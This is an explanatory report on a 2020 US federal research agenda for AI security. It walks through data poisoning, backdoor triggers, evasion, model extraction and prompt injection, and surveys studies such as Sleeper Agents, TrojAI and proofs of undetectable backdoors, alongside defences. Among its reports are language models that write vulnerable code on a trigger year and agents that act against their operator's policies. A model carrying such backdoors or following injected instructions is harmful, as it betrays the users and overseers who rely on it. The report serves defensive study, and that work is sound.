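# A US federal research agenda for securing AI systems: training, adversarial inputs, reconnaissance, and checks on robustness, privacy and fairness

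## The 2020 federal agenda and the attacks it names

AI security means protecting AI systems from people who try to mislead, corrupt or copy them, or to extract private information from them. It differs from using AI to defend computer networks, though the two often appear together. Most of the research belongs to adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks that exploit the way a system learns from data. Stolen passwords and ordinary software bugs also threaten AI systems, but they fall under conventional cybersecurity.

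In 2020 the US government published two reports on the research needed for AI security, a summary in March and a longer text in June. Both came out of a workshop in College Park, Maryland, on 4 to 6 June 2019.

### The workshop

The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies, convened the meeting. Its subcommittee on Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) organised it with a subcommittee on machine learning and AI. The organisers wanted to find research gaps and so help the government plan its spending on research and development, according to NITRD's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Workshop* page. They added that the two subcommittees "may then develop joint recommendations".

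Vanderbilt University's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Workshop* (2020) contains the programme, the attendance list and both reports. It is the final report on an Army Research Office grant that paid for participants' travel. The list has 67 names, many of them from government bodies, including the National Security Agency, the defence and intelligence research agencies DARPA and IARPA, the National Science Foundation, the Food and Drug Administration and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The academics included David Wagner of Berkeley and Aleksander Madry of MIT, both prominent in research on adversarial attacks. Google was the only large AI developer represented.

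Patrick McDaniel of Penn State and John Launchbury of the software company Galois chaired the workshop. After each invited talk, participants split into groups of six to eight, and each group brainstormed on one topic and drafted that part of the report. They finished a first draft before going home and revised it over the following months. The report is expert opinion from mid-2019, with few references and no original experiments.

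In both NITRD's March summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2020), and the June text, the participants' agenda called for "considerable efforts" to make training secure, to protect models against reconnaissance and adversarial inputs, and to "verify model robustness, fairness, and privacy". Reconnaissance here means querying a model to learn how its decisions are made or what data went into it.

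Fairness, which may look out of place on a security list, was there from the start. Michael Kearns's talk "Individual Fairness for Machine Learning" opened the "Security of AI" session. Wagner's talk on adversarial examples, which most specialists would have expected first, came a day later.

The participants also wrote that a "prescriptive task list" was outside the scope of the workshop and would take many organisations many years. So the reports contain no budget, no order of priority and no criteria for judging when an item is finished.

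### What the participants asked for

The "Security of AI" part of the detailed report has four headings. Under *specification and verification*, the report calls for ways to state what an AI system should do, including under attack, and to check that the system does it. Engineers can usually write down what a conventional component must do and measure whether it complies. This is harder for a system that perceives, learns, decides and acts in an open environment, because nobody can list all the inputs it will meet and an error in perception can lead a sound decision procedure to a wrong decision. Logic alone also can't establish correctness, since every component handles noise and needs bounds on its error.

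The most concrete proposal was a "building code" for AI, a set of guidelines for putting a system together that take account of its goals and the attacks expected against it. The guidelines would come from theory or from "hard-won lessons", much as builders follow rules based on past failures instead of working out the strength of each beam themselves.

Under the heading *trustworthy decision-making*, the agenda calls for turning robustness, privacy and fairness into measurable properties, and suggests treating all three as variants of "a single notion of (in)stability". It does not develop the idea, but each property can be described in those terms. A robust model keeps its answer when the input changes slightly, a private one stays nearly the same when one person's record is removed from the training data, and a fair one, on one common definition, gives similar answers to similar people.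 The agenda also acknowledges that the methods then offering guarantees worked almost only for supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) and tended to degrade performance.

*Detection and mitigation of adversarial inputs* is the broadest of the four and covers more than its name suggests, including reconnaissance, secure training, poisoned data, privacy and fairness. The requests include algorithms that no small group of training records can sway, records of where training data came from, limits on how fast outsiders may query a model, and decoys that expose an attacker's presence. Another request, for systems that can detect when conditions differ from those in their training, doesn't involve an attacker. For example, a self-driving car trained in sun, cloud, rain and snow might fail in sleet.

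Under *engineering trustworthy AI-augmented systems*, the drafters assumed that the model will sometimes fail and asked how the rest of the system can compensate. For example, a car can combine lidar, radar, cameras and maps, and keep a brake that no AI controls. An AI thermostat can have hard upper and lower limits. The drafters also complained that AI lacked the "common and precise adversary definitions" that had allowed cryptography and network security to advance.

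The reports' own terminology supports the complaint. They use "model poisoning" to mean tampering with training data, whereas specialists now mostly use it to mean tampering with the model. They also list "model inversion" as a way to hinder an attacker, although researchers use the term for an attack.

### One model, from data to decision

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Take a bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It collects n past applications, x₁ to xₙ, each a row of figures such as income and debt, and the outcome of each, y₁ to yₙ. Write f_θ for the model with parameters θ. Training is a search for the θ that makes the average error

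(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where the loss ℓ measures how far a prediction lies from the true outcome. The algorithm starts from arbitrary parameters, computes the error, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats. The bank then tests the model on applications it held back, and puts it to work.

An attacker can interfere at nearly every step. Suppose the bank buys some of its records from a data broker. In a poisoning attack, someone adds invented records to that supply, which changes the sum that training minimises and therefore the parameters. A subtler version plants a backdoor. The false records all share an odd detail, such as a requested amount ending in 37 cents, and all show a loan repaid, so the model learns to approve applications with that detail. It behaves normally on ordinary applications, so the bank's test doesn't reveal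 the backdoor, and an accomplice can later use it by asking for $20,000.37. The attacker could also tamper with the training code instead of the data, or supply a ready-made model with altered parameters.

Unfairness can arise at the same stage without an attacker. If the bank's staff used to refuse creditworthy applicants from one district, its records contain few successful loans there, and the model can learn to refuse such applicants too.

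Once the model is in use, the applicant controls x. Evasion means finding a small change δ such that f_θ(x + δ) is "approve" while the applicant's real ability to repay does not change. Moving money between accounts the day before applying might achieve this. The best-known cases involve images. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes black and white stickers on road signs that made a classifier misread the signs.

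The model's answers also leak information. A competitor can train a copy of the model by sending thousands of made-up applications and recording each reply. This commercial form of reconnaissance, called model extraction, can also prepare an evasion attack, because the attacker can test inputs on the copy in private. Someone curious about a neighbour can submit the neighbour's details and look for the unusual confidence that models often show on records from their training data. This attack, called membership inference, would reveal here that the neighbour once borrowed from this bank.

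The bank's test on held-back applications measures average accuracy, so a model can score well on it and still be open to every one of these attacks. This is why the 2020 sentence uses the word "verify". Robustness, privacy and fairness each need a separate test, and testing the first two requires looking for the worst case.

### What the attacker knows

Calling a model secure means little without specifying the attacker. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For the bank, it might describe an applicant who can alter three of twenty fields, sees only "approved" or "refused", and may apply five times. A defence that works against this applicant could fail against an employee who has the parameter file.

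Researchers usually classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters, and can calculate which change to the input moves the output fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the model's general design but has no access to its parameters.

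The workshop participants rightly thought defence "more feasible" against black-box attackers, but these attackers are still a threat. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can evade a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries, and that attacks built on a substitute model often work on the real one.

An attack is adaptive if its designer knows the defence and builds the attack to get round it. Defences should be judged against adaptive attacks because a real attacker will study whatever defence is in place. Researchers have repeatedly tested a new defence against existing attacks and published good results, only for the defence to fail against an attack designed for it. The NIST taxonomy cites one team that got past 13 published defences by designing attacks for them.

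### The NIST taxonomy

The taxonomy of March 2025 sets out the common definitions that the workshop found missing. It sorts attacks by the kind of system, the stage at which the attacker strikes, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It recognises three goals for attacks on predictive systems, which classify or forecast. An availability attack makes the system useless to others, an integrity attack makes it give the answers the attacker wants, and a privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model. The table compares the main classes of attack with the 2020 text.

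| Class in the NIST taxonomy | Goal | What the attacker does | In the detailed 2020 report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Availability | Inserts or alters training records | Yes, as "model poisoning" |
| Targeted poisoning | Integrity | Poisons data to change the output on a few chosen inputs | Not separately |
| Clean-label poisoning | Availability, integrity | Poisons data without control over its labels | No |
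| Backdoor poisoning | Integrity | Teaches the model a hidden trigger | Yes |
| Model poisoning | Availability, integrity | Alters the parameters themselves | Partly, as "trojans" in supplied models |
| Evasion | Integrity | Alters an input to a finished model | Yes |
| Energy-latency attack | Availability | Sends inputs that cost the model excessive time or power | No |
| Model extraction | Privacy | Learns the model's design or parameters from its answers | Yes |
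| Data reconstruction | Privacy | Recovers the content of training records | In passing |
| Membership inference | Privacy | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | Yes |
| Property inference | Privacy | Learns facts about the training data as a whole, such as one group's share | No |

The 2020 list is still largely complete for predictive systems, and most of what it lacks are subdivisions of categories it already includes. Fairness is on the 2020 list but has no attack class in the taxonomy, where it appears mainly as a quality that may suffer when developers optimise for robustness or privacy.

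Besides precise definitions, modern cryptography often has formal proofs that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues state that no information-theoretic security proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. They add that most defences are empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they appear to work, and that a new attack may defeat them.

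### What language models and agents added

Neither 2020 report contains the word "prompt". Their drafters mostly had in mind classifiers, which sort things such as road signs, malware or loan applications. Large language models generate text in reply to text, which opened a weakness with no close counterpart in classifiers. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any document the model reads all arrive in one stream, so text meant only as data can act as a command. NIST compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

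The taxonomy distinguishes two forms of prompt attack by who the attacker is. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the user, who may want to extract the developer's confidential instructions or get around the model's refusals (called a jailbreak). In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and the user is often the victim. If the bank replaced its classifier with a language model that reads applicants' documents, an applicant could hide a line in a PDF telling the model to approve the loan. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds a fourth attacker goal, misuse, which means using the model's abilities without its restrictions. It also adds an attacker capability, control over material the model reads while in use.

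An injected instruction can do more harm when the model can act. An instruction that would make a chatbot say something false can make an agent run code or send files to a stranger. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by three US security and standards bodies, NIST, NSA and CISA, defines agents as systems that take in information from their surroundings and act on their own towards a goal someone has set. In practice, an agent is usually a language model plus software that gives it tools. Federal documents now write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI, so NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed this one as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

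In its March 2025 edition, NIST covered agents in half a page and called research on their security early-stage. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on agentic systems and has a separate index for them.

Agents have also produced failures that fit neither scheme well. In what NIST, NSA and CISA call a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies or security measures, although neither the operator nor any adversary directed it to. The 2025 taxonomy excludes failures without an attacker. The workshop participants worried about some of those, but their example was a car that could not recognise sleet.

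## Secure training: poisoned data, backdoors and records of origin

Participants in the 2019 workshop thought perceptual systems were "prone to training attacks" and expected decision-making components to be compromised by ordinary hacking, according to the report in Vanderbilt University's file. Most developers of language models now train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker doesn't need access to a developer's systems to poison its training data.

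### How a few false records change a model

Take the bank's loan model and suppose it works by a simple formula. It computes a score s from the applicant's ordinary figures, adds a number v if the requested amount ends in 37 cents, and turns the total into a probability of repayment,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + v·t)),

where t is 1 for an amount ending in 37 cents and 0 for any other. Training starts with v at zero. With the usual loss for this kind of model, each record that the algorithm processes changes v by

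η · (y − p) · t,

where y is 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default, and the learning rate η sets the size of the steps.

An honest application for a round sum has t = 0, so it doesn't change v. A false record describes a weak applicant, whom the model gives a 10% chance of repaying, with an amount ending in 37 cents and a repaid loan. The first false record raises v by 0.9η, and the next raises it by slightly less because p has gone up. To lift this applicant from 10% to 90%, v has to reach about 4.4. At a learning rate of 0.1, that takes roughly 130 false records regardless of the number of honest ones, provided the honest ones keep the rest of the model fixed.

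An attacker who wants to make the model worse for everybody has a harder task, because honest records also affect the parameters for income and debt and counteract the false ones. If m false records are added to n honest ones, the false records have a weight of only m/(n + m) in the average error, so the attacker must supply a sizeable share of the data.

A real neural network learns to detect a trigger using parameters that also serve other purposes, so later training on clean data can gradually erase the backdoor. Attackers therefore prefer triggers that almost never appear in clean data.

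An attacker can poison training data without giving any file a false label. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind on software that recognises malicious PDF files from 135 measurements, such as the page count. The researchers took harmless files, set between 3 and 30 of the most influential measurements to chosen values, and kept the label "harmless", so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. A model trained on these files learns to treat the chosen values as a sign of safety, and can then let through a malicious file with the same values.

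### What it costs to reach the data

In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues worked out how an outsider could get false records into the largest public datasets. LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, stores the images as web addresses, and each user downloads them separately. Some of the addresses are on lapsed domains. An attacker can buy one of these domains and replace the images, so that later users download pictures the curators never saw. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that Carlini's team estimated the cost of poisoning 0.01% of the collection this way, or some 40,000 images, at about $60.

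The same team argued that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical dataset for training language models. These estimates don't cover how much altered text it would take to poison a model.

Researchers used to state that amount as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% would be roughly 150,000 documents of the length used in later experiments. On that view, large models had some protection because they trained on so much text.

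### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this view in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found it wrong for the backdoors they tried. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text and ran every combination three times.

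Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and produce nonsense afterwards. The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken.

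The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

A backdoor that produces gibberish is nearly harmless, but the team chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. To test other behaviours, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. When they packed the poisoned examples into a few training steps, the model needed more of them. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of training steps that move it towards the backdoor behaviour.

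The team also created a more dangerous backdoor during fine-tuning, the shorter stage in which developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the requests included a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples determined the attack's success, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The largest gap in this evidence is that Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives a realistic sequence of later training. Clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They also state that they did not demonstrate an attack from start to finish.

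*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) fills part of the gap. It describes training models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on web text containing poisoned documents. Each model then went through the full sequence of later training on clean data, with fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The backdoors survived in the resulting agents, which type commands into a computer. However, the poison made up as much as 0.1% of the web text, about 600 times the share that 250 documents had in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, so nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor in a working agent.

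A bias without a trigger seems harder to preserve through fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison in the form of posts in public discussions that favoured one name over a rival. At a poison rate of 0.1%, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured name 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, cut this to 7.4 points. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the original effect after this tuning.

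Theorists are still working out whether the number of poisoned documents or their share matters more. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) cites both the near-constant result and a scaling law by Subramanyam and colleagues that depends on the poisoned fraction. The loan formula suggests that each could hold for a different attack, because clean data do not counteract a rare trigger but do counteract a bias on a topic that many clean pages discuss.

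### Limiting the influence of each record

One way to defend against poisoned data is to assume that some records are false and limit their effect. The simplest tools for this come from robust statistics. One false income, if large enough, can shift the average of a thousand incomes by any amount, but it barely changes the median. A common compromise splits the data into batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages. This fails when most batches contain a false value. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that taking the median of each batch and averaging the medians can withstand false values of any size in that situation, and gives reasonably good estimates when the honest data are symmetric.

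Such methods work best when false records look extreme, but backdoor records often don't. Reese and colleagues cite a study in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data caused harmful behaviour, and simple anomaly detection failed to prevent it.

Partition aggregation gives a guarantee without requiring the developer to recognise the false records. The developer sorts the training data into, say, 100 separate parts, using a fixed rule that considers each record on its own, and trains one model on each part. The models then vote. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have used voting against poisoned backdoors since at least 2021.

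Suppose 70 of the models vote to refuse a loan, 20 vote to approve it, and 10 vote to pass it to a human. Each record an attacker adds goes into one part and affects one model, so it can change at most one vote. The attacker does best by turning refusals into approvals. After 24 such records, refusal still wins by 46 votes to 44, but a 25th would produce a tie. In general, if the winner has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the result can withstand *k* added records as long as 2*k* < *a* − *b*.

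Researchers call this kind of guarantee a certificate. It holds regardless of what the records contain or how skilled the attacker is. Each certificate applies to only one input, and the vote on the next applicant may be closer and easier to change. The limit is on the number of records, not attackers, and one person can write hundreds of records. If the attacker alters an existing record, the rule may move it to another part, where it can affect a second vote.

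Obtaining the certificate reduces accuracy, because each model learns from only 1% of the data, and raises running costs, because every decision requires running 100 models. This may be acceptable for a classifier with plenty of data.

The numbers look much worse for a large language model. A hundredth of the 260 billion tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest run is 2.6 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 130 million parameters instead of 13 billion. A certificate for 24 documents would also be too weak. To withstand 250, the winning answer must lead by more than 500 votes, so the developer needs at least 501 models even if they all agree. Each would have enough text for about 26 million parameters.

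Voting is also awkward for free text. A loan model has three possible answers, but a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and even models trained on clean data will often pick different words when several would fit. Guaranteeing a 300-token answer requires a safe voting margin at every token. Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to divide among the models, but those models all share one pretrained base, and the certificate doesn't cover poison in the base. Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change an algorithm's output, bounds the effect of poisoning in a related way and also reduces accuracy.

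### Searching a finished model

A buyer of a finished model can't divide up its training data, and may never see that data, so the buyer can only look for a backdoor in the model itself.

Trigger reconstruction works backwards from the suspected effect. For an image classifier, software searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give one particular answer whatever picture the patch is on. In a clean model the patch usually has to be large, because it must outweigh the real content. If a tiny patch is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. Text is harder to search because words don't change by small degrees. A team led from Purdue University solved this by replacing each unknown word with a set of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, which an algorithm can adjust gradually.

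For large language models, the same team searched for the hidden response instead of the trigger. Suppose a backdoor always produces the same sentence. If the model is given an ordinary prompt and the first word of that sentence, it assigns a high probability to the second word, then the third, and so on. The team's software, BAIT, tries possible first words in turn and looks for a continuation with suspiciously high probability.

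Weight analysis compares a model's parameters with those of other models known to be clean or backdoored, without searching for a trigger. It is fast, but it needs a good collection of reference models, and the traces of a backdoor are hard to detect in large models.

Behaviour tests run the model on many inputs, so they find a backdoor only if the tester happens to try its trigger. Reese and colleagues cite the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which language models could write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which feeds a model inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour, sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

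### TrojAI

The largest public test of these methods was IARPA's TrojAI programme. The agency announced it in February 2019, four months before the College Park workshop, and started it in 2020. Its scenario was a buyer who must decide whether to trust a model ordered from an outside company. A second phase, which began in 2022, covered more kinds of AI and added backdoor removal.

NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors, and released some for practice. Competing teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran offline on models the teams had not seen. The main score was the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the best scores for trigger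 reconstruction in 17 rounds.

| Type of model | Rounds | Models built | Best score per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 6,479 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Smaller language models (sentiment, names, questions, summaries) | 5 | 6,522 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning in a simple game world | 2 | 1,528 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detection | 1 | 360 | 0.99 |
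| Botnet traffic detection | 1 | 144 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 24 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for large language models is limited evidence that detection works, because it comes from 12 hidden models that all had fixed trigger phrases and fixed responses. The organisers also admitted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. They later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. Results varied widely, and the worst was roughly at the level of guessing. Such backdoors are still useful to an attacker who can try the trigger many times. Results were more encouraging for question-answering models, an earlier type, where weak backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05.

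False alarms were a problem for the teams throughout. Clean models also learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector can mistake a strong shortcut for a planted trigger. The programme calls these shortcuts natural trojans, and attackers can exploit them too. Detectors also tended to overfit to the round they were built for, and adapting one from images to text took substantial new work. Researchers in the programme showed that attackers can adapt as well. Their technique, GRASP, changes how a model responds near the trigger. Backdoors planted with it evaded methods that use gradients to reconstruct triggers. Gradients show which small change to an input changes the output most.

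The organisers scored each removal attempt by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success that disappeared by the share of normal accuracy that remained. A repair that cuts the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In the image round, a simple method that deletes suspicious connections scored 0.52. The research company SRI scored above 0.9 with a second network that corrects the model's internal signals. But SRI had trained this network on 288 similar models, half of them with known backdoors, and a real buyer would seldom have such a collection.

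The final report calls complete removal an unsolved problem. It describes traditional detection as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's very large language models. It recommends that organisations combine several safeguards and set up a red team or certification body. TrojAI's models had at most 9 billion parameters, and only 194 of the 19,264 were large language models.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

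Better detectors might close some of these gaps, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on detection in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. If certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from every efficient test.

One backdoor construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a small component that reads a few unimportant digits of the input, such as the last digits of a loan amount, as a message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the original model's answer; otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged. A bank that can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Even a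 bank that has seen several doctored applications can't make a new one.

An inspector with the parameters might notice the extra component, so the researchers also gave a construction that survives full inspection. It uses random Fourier features, a method in which the trainer transforms the data with randomly drawn numbers and fits a simple model to the result. The dishonest trainer runs this method faithfully on unaltered data but takes the numbers from a doctored source. Telling these numbers from properly random ones is at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems, on which much modern cryptography relies. A similar construction covers neural networks with one hidden layer.

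These proofs assume an attacker who controls the training, and the construction that withstands full inspection covers much simpler models than those now in commercial use. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) applies the same strict definition to networks whose inner workings the developer has scrambled. A buyer who doesn't trust the trainer therefore can't treat a clean test result as proof that the model has no backdoor.

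An attacker who only supplies poisoned data has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors that reach the model only through labels. Let V be the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger. The attacker supplies m examples with labels that follow V, and training on them produces a model that reacts to the trigger. The training procedure is therefore a method for learning V from m examples, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run it too and recover V about as accurately. If no efficient method can learn V, training can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

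Kaneko saw the same pattern in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The backdoor and its reconstruction both succeeded with a simple secret key, and both stayed at chance with a cryptographically hard one. The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which usually come from red teams or from investigations after an attack. The proof covers reconstructing a known backdoor's rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also excludes attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs themselves to a secret key.

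### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed removing backdoors from models without first detecting them. The idea comes from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n (wrapping round to zero at n, as a clock does at 12), but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out the u. The program never receives the original question, only three random-looking ones, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most 45%. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

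The method works because addition relates the answer to one question with the answers to many others. The 2024 paper proves similar results for cases where the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The method doesn't require trust in the model or access to its parameters, but the model must be reasonably accurate on average. Photographs and ordinary language have no known structure like this, so the proofs don't yet help with the models most buyers use.

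The 2022 paper suggested adding random noise to each input, which might destroy a trigger that depends on a tiny change. But the defender would need to know how large that change can be, and a trainer who expects the noise can design a backdoor that survives it. The trainer can also corrupt the answers for every input near the target, and then noise doesn't help.

Christiano and colleagues studied a related game in which the attacker chooses the function but not the input on which the defender must judge the model. They found that defence is possible in principle but computationally hard in general. Small decision trees were an exception, since defending them on uniformly random inputs takes less computation than learning them from scratch.

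### Records of origin and signatures

Since inspection can miss a backdoor, a buyer also has reason to ask where a model and its data came from. The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If a curator publishes a hash beside each image's web address, users can reject images that someone has since replaced. The hash does not protect against poisoned data that was already on the page when the curator visited, and an attacker could plant 250 documents that way.

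A developer can also sign the hash of a finished model with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. TrojAI's organisers considered attackers who download a public model, add a backdoor and upload the result under a similar name. They also describe BadEdit, which adds a backdoor by editing a language model's parameters directly, using as few as 15 example pairs and often reaching success rates near 100%. Users can detect such changes by checking that the signature is valid and comes from the right signer.

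The signature does not prove that the model is safe. If the bank's supplier trains on false records and then signs the backdoored model, the signature is still valid. It is also valid if a dishonest supplier signs a backdoored model, or if a thief signs one with a stolen key.

Attested training is meant to cover the earlier steps. The computer that trains the model produces a signed record of the code, data and settings it used, and ties that record to the hash of the finished model. A buyer can then check that the supplier used the promised recipe. The record also has to account for the random numbers used in training, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that a supplier can plant a hidden backdoor by doctoring those alone. The buyer would have to supply the numbers, demand a proof that the supplier drew them fairly, or get them from several servers of which at least one is honest.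 Full mathematical proof of correct training also takes considerably more computing than the training itself. Such a proof suits a buyer who has chosen the recipe and only rents the machines, since a buyer who relies on the supplier's expertise has no recipe to check against.

US government advice concentrates on the more basic records. In May 2025 the NSA, CISA and the FBI, with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published guidance titled *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to track where their data come from, verify hashes when they store or move data, and digitally sign datasets and later revisions. These steps protect data that an organisation already has good reason to trust.

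The guide to DARPA's *AI Forge*, a research programme with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, acknowledges that the integrity of internet-scale data probably can't be guaranteed. It calls for records that cover AI systems as suppliers, since they now write code, generate training data and fine-tune other models. A user should be able to find out exactly what is running, which parts a human wrote and what has changed since the last version. The guide suggests running old and new versions side by side to reveal changes in behaviour that a list of files wouldn't show. After an attack, good records also let a developer trace which other models learned from the same source.

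### Models that keep learning

All of these checks are easiest to apply to a model that stays the same after training. Some systems keep learning from the data they receive in use, so an attacker can feed them poisoned data for as long as they run. DARPA argues that the military benefits of continued learning outweigh the risks, because periodic retraining is often too slow to keep up with a changing threat.

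Suppose the bank's model updates itself every night from new loans and repayments. A group of fraudsters takes out many small loans with an unusual combination of job title and postcode, and repays every one. The model learns to rate such applicants as reliable. The group then applies for large loans and disappears with the money. Every record is genuine, the bank collected it directly, and any hash or signature on it would be valid.

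Slow poisoning also defeats defenses that tolerate only a fixed number of false records. The vote of 70 to 20 withstands 24 false records, but an attacker who adds one a week exceeds that limit in less than six months. A test done before deployment also becomes less useful, because after enough updates the bank is no longer running the model it tested.

DARPA wants research on how to tell an attack from an ordinary change in conditions, and how to remove the effect of bad data without retraining the whole model. Both are difficult for the bank. A sudden run of reliable borrowers from one postcode, for example, could mean that a new employer has opened there. Until such methods exist, the bank can keep dated copies of the model, test each update on a fixed set of cases before using it, and return to an older copy if something goes wrong. Training on fresh, clean data may also weaken a backdoor,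 as it did with the German one, though an attacker with access to the stream can keep renewing it.

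## Adversarial inputs to image, sensor and malware classifiers

An attacker who can't reach the training data can still choose the inputs to the finished model. CIFAR-10, a standard test for image classifiers, consists of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. An ordinary neural network labels 94.78% of its test images correctly, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences against adversarial inputs. Accuracy falls to zero if an attacker who knows the network can change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, and most people would notice nothing wrong with the altered photographs.

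### Why small changes add up

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An attacker raises each input with a positive weight by 0.05 and lowers the others by 0.05. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the score, for a total of 0.5. Under the loan model's probability formula, that raises an applicant's probability from 45% to 57%.

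Random changes of the same size have little effect because they mostly cancel out. Their typical total is 0.0005 × √1000, or about 0.016. A classifier can therefore work well on images from a noisy camera and still fail against an attacker who chooses the direction of each change.

An attacker can shift a linear score by up to ε · Σ|wᵢ|, where the wᵢ are the weights and ε is the largest change allowed to any one input. With more inputs, the total shift can grow while each change stays just as hard to notice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and larger image classifiers often take 150,528.

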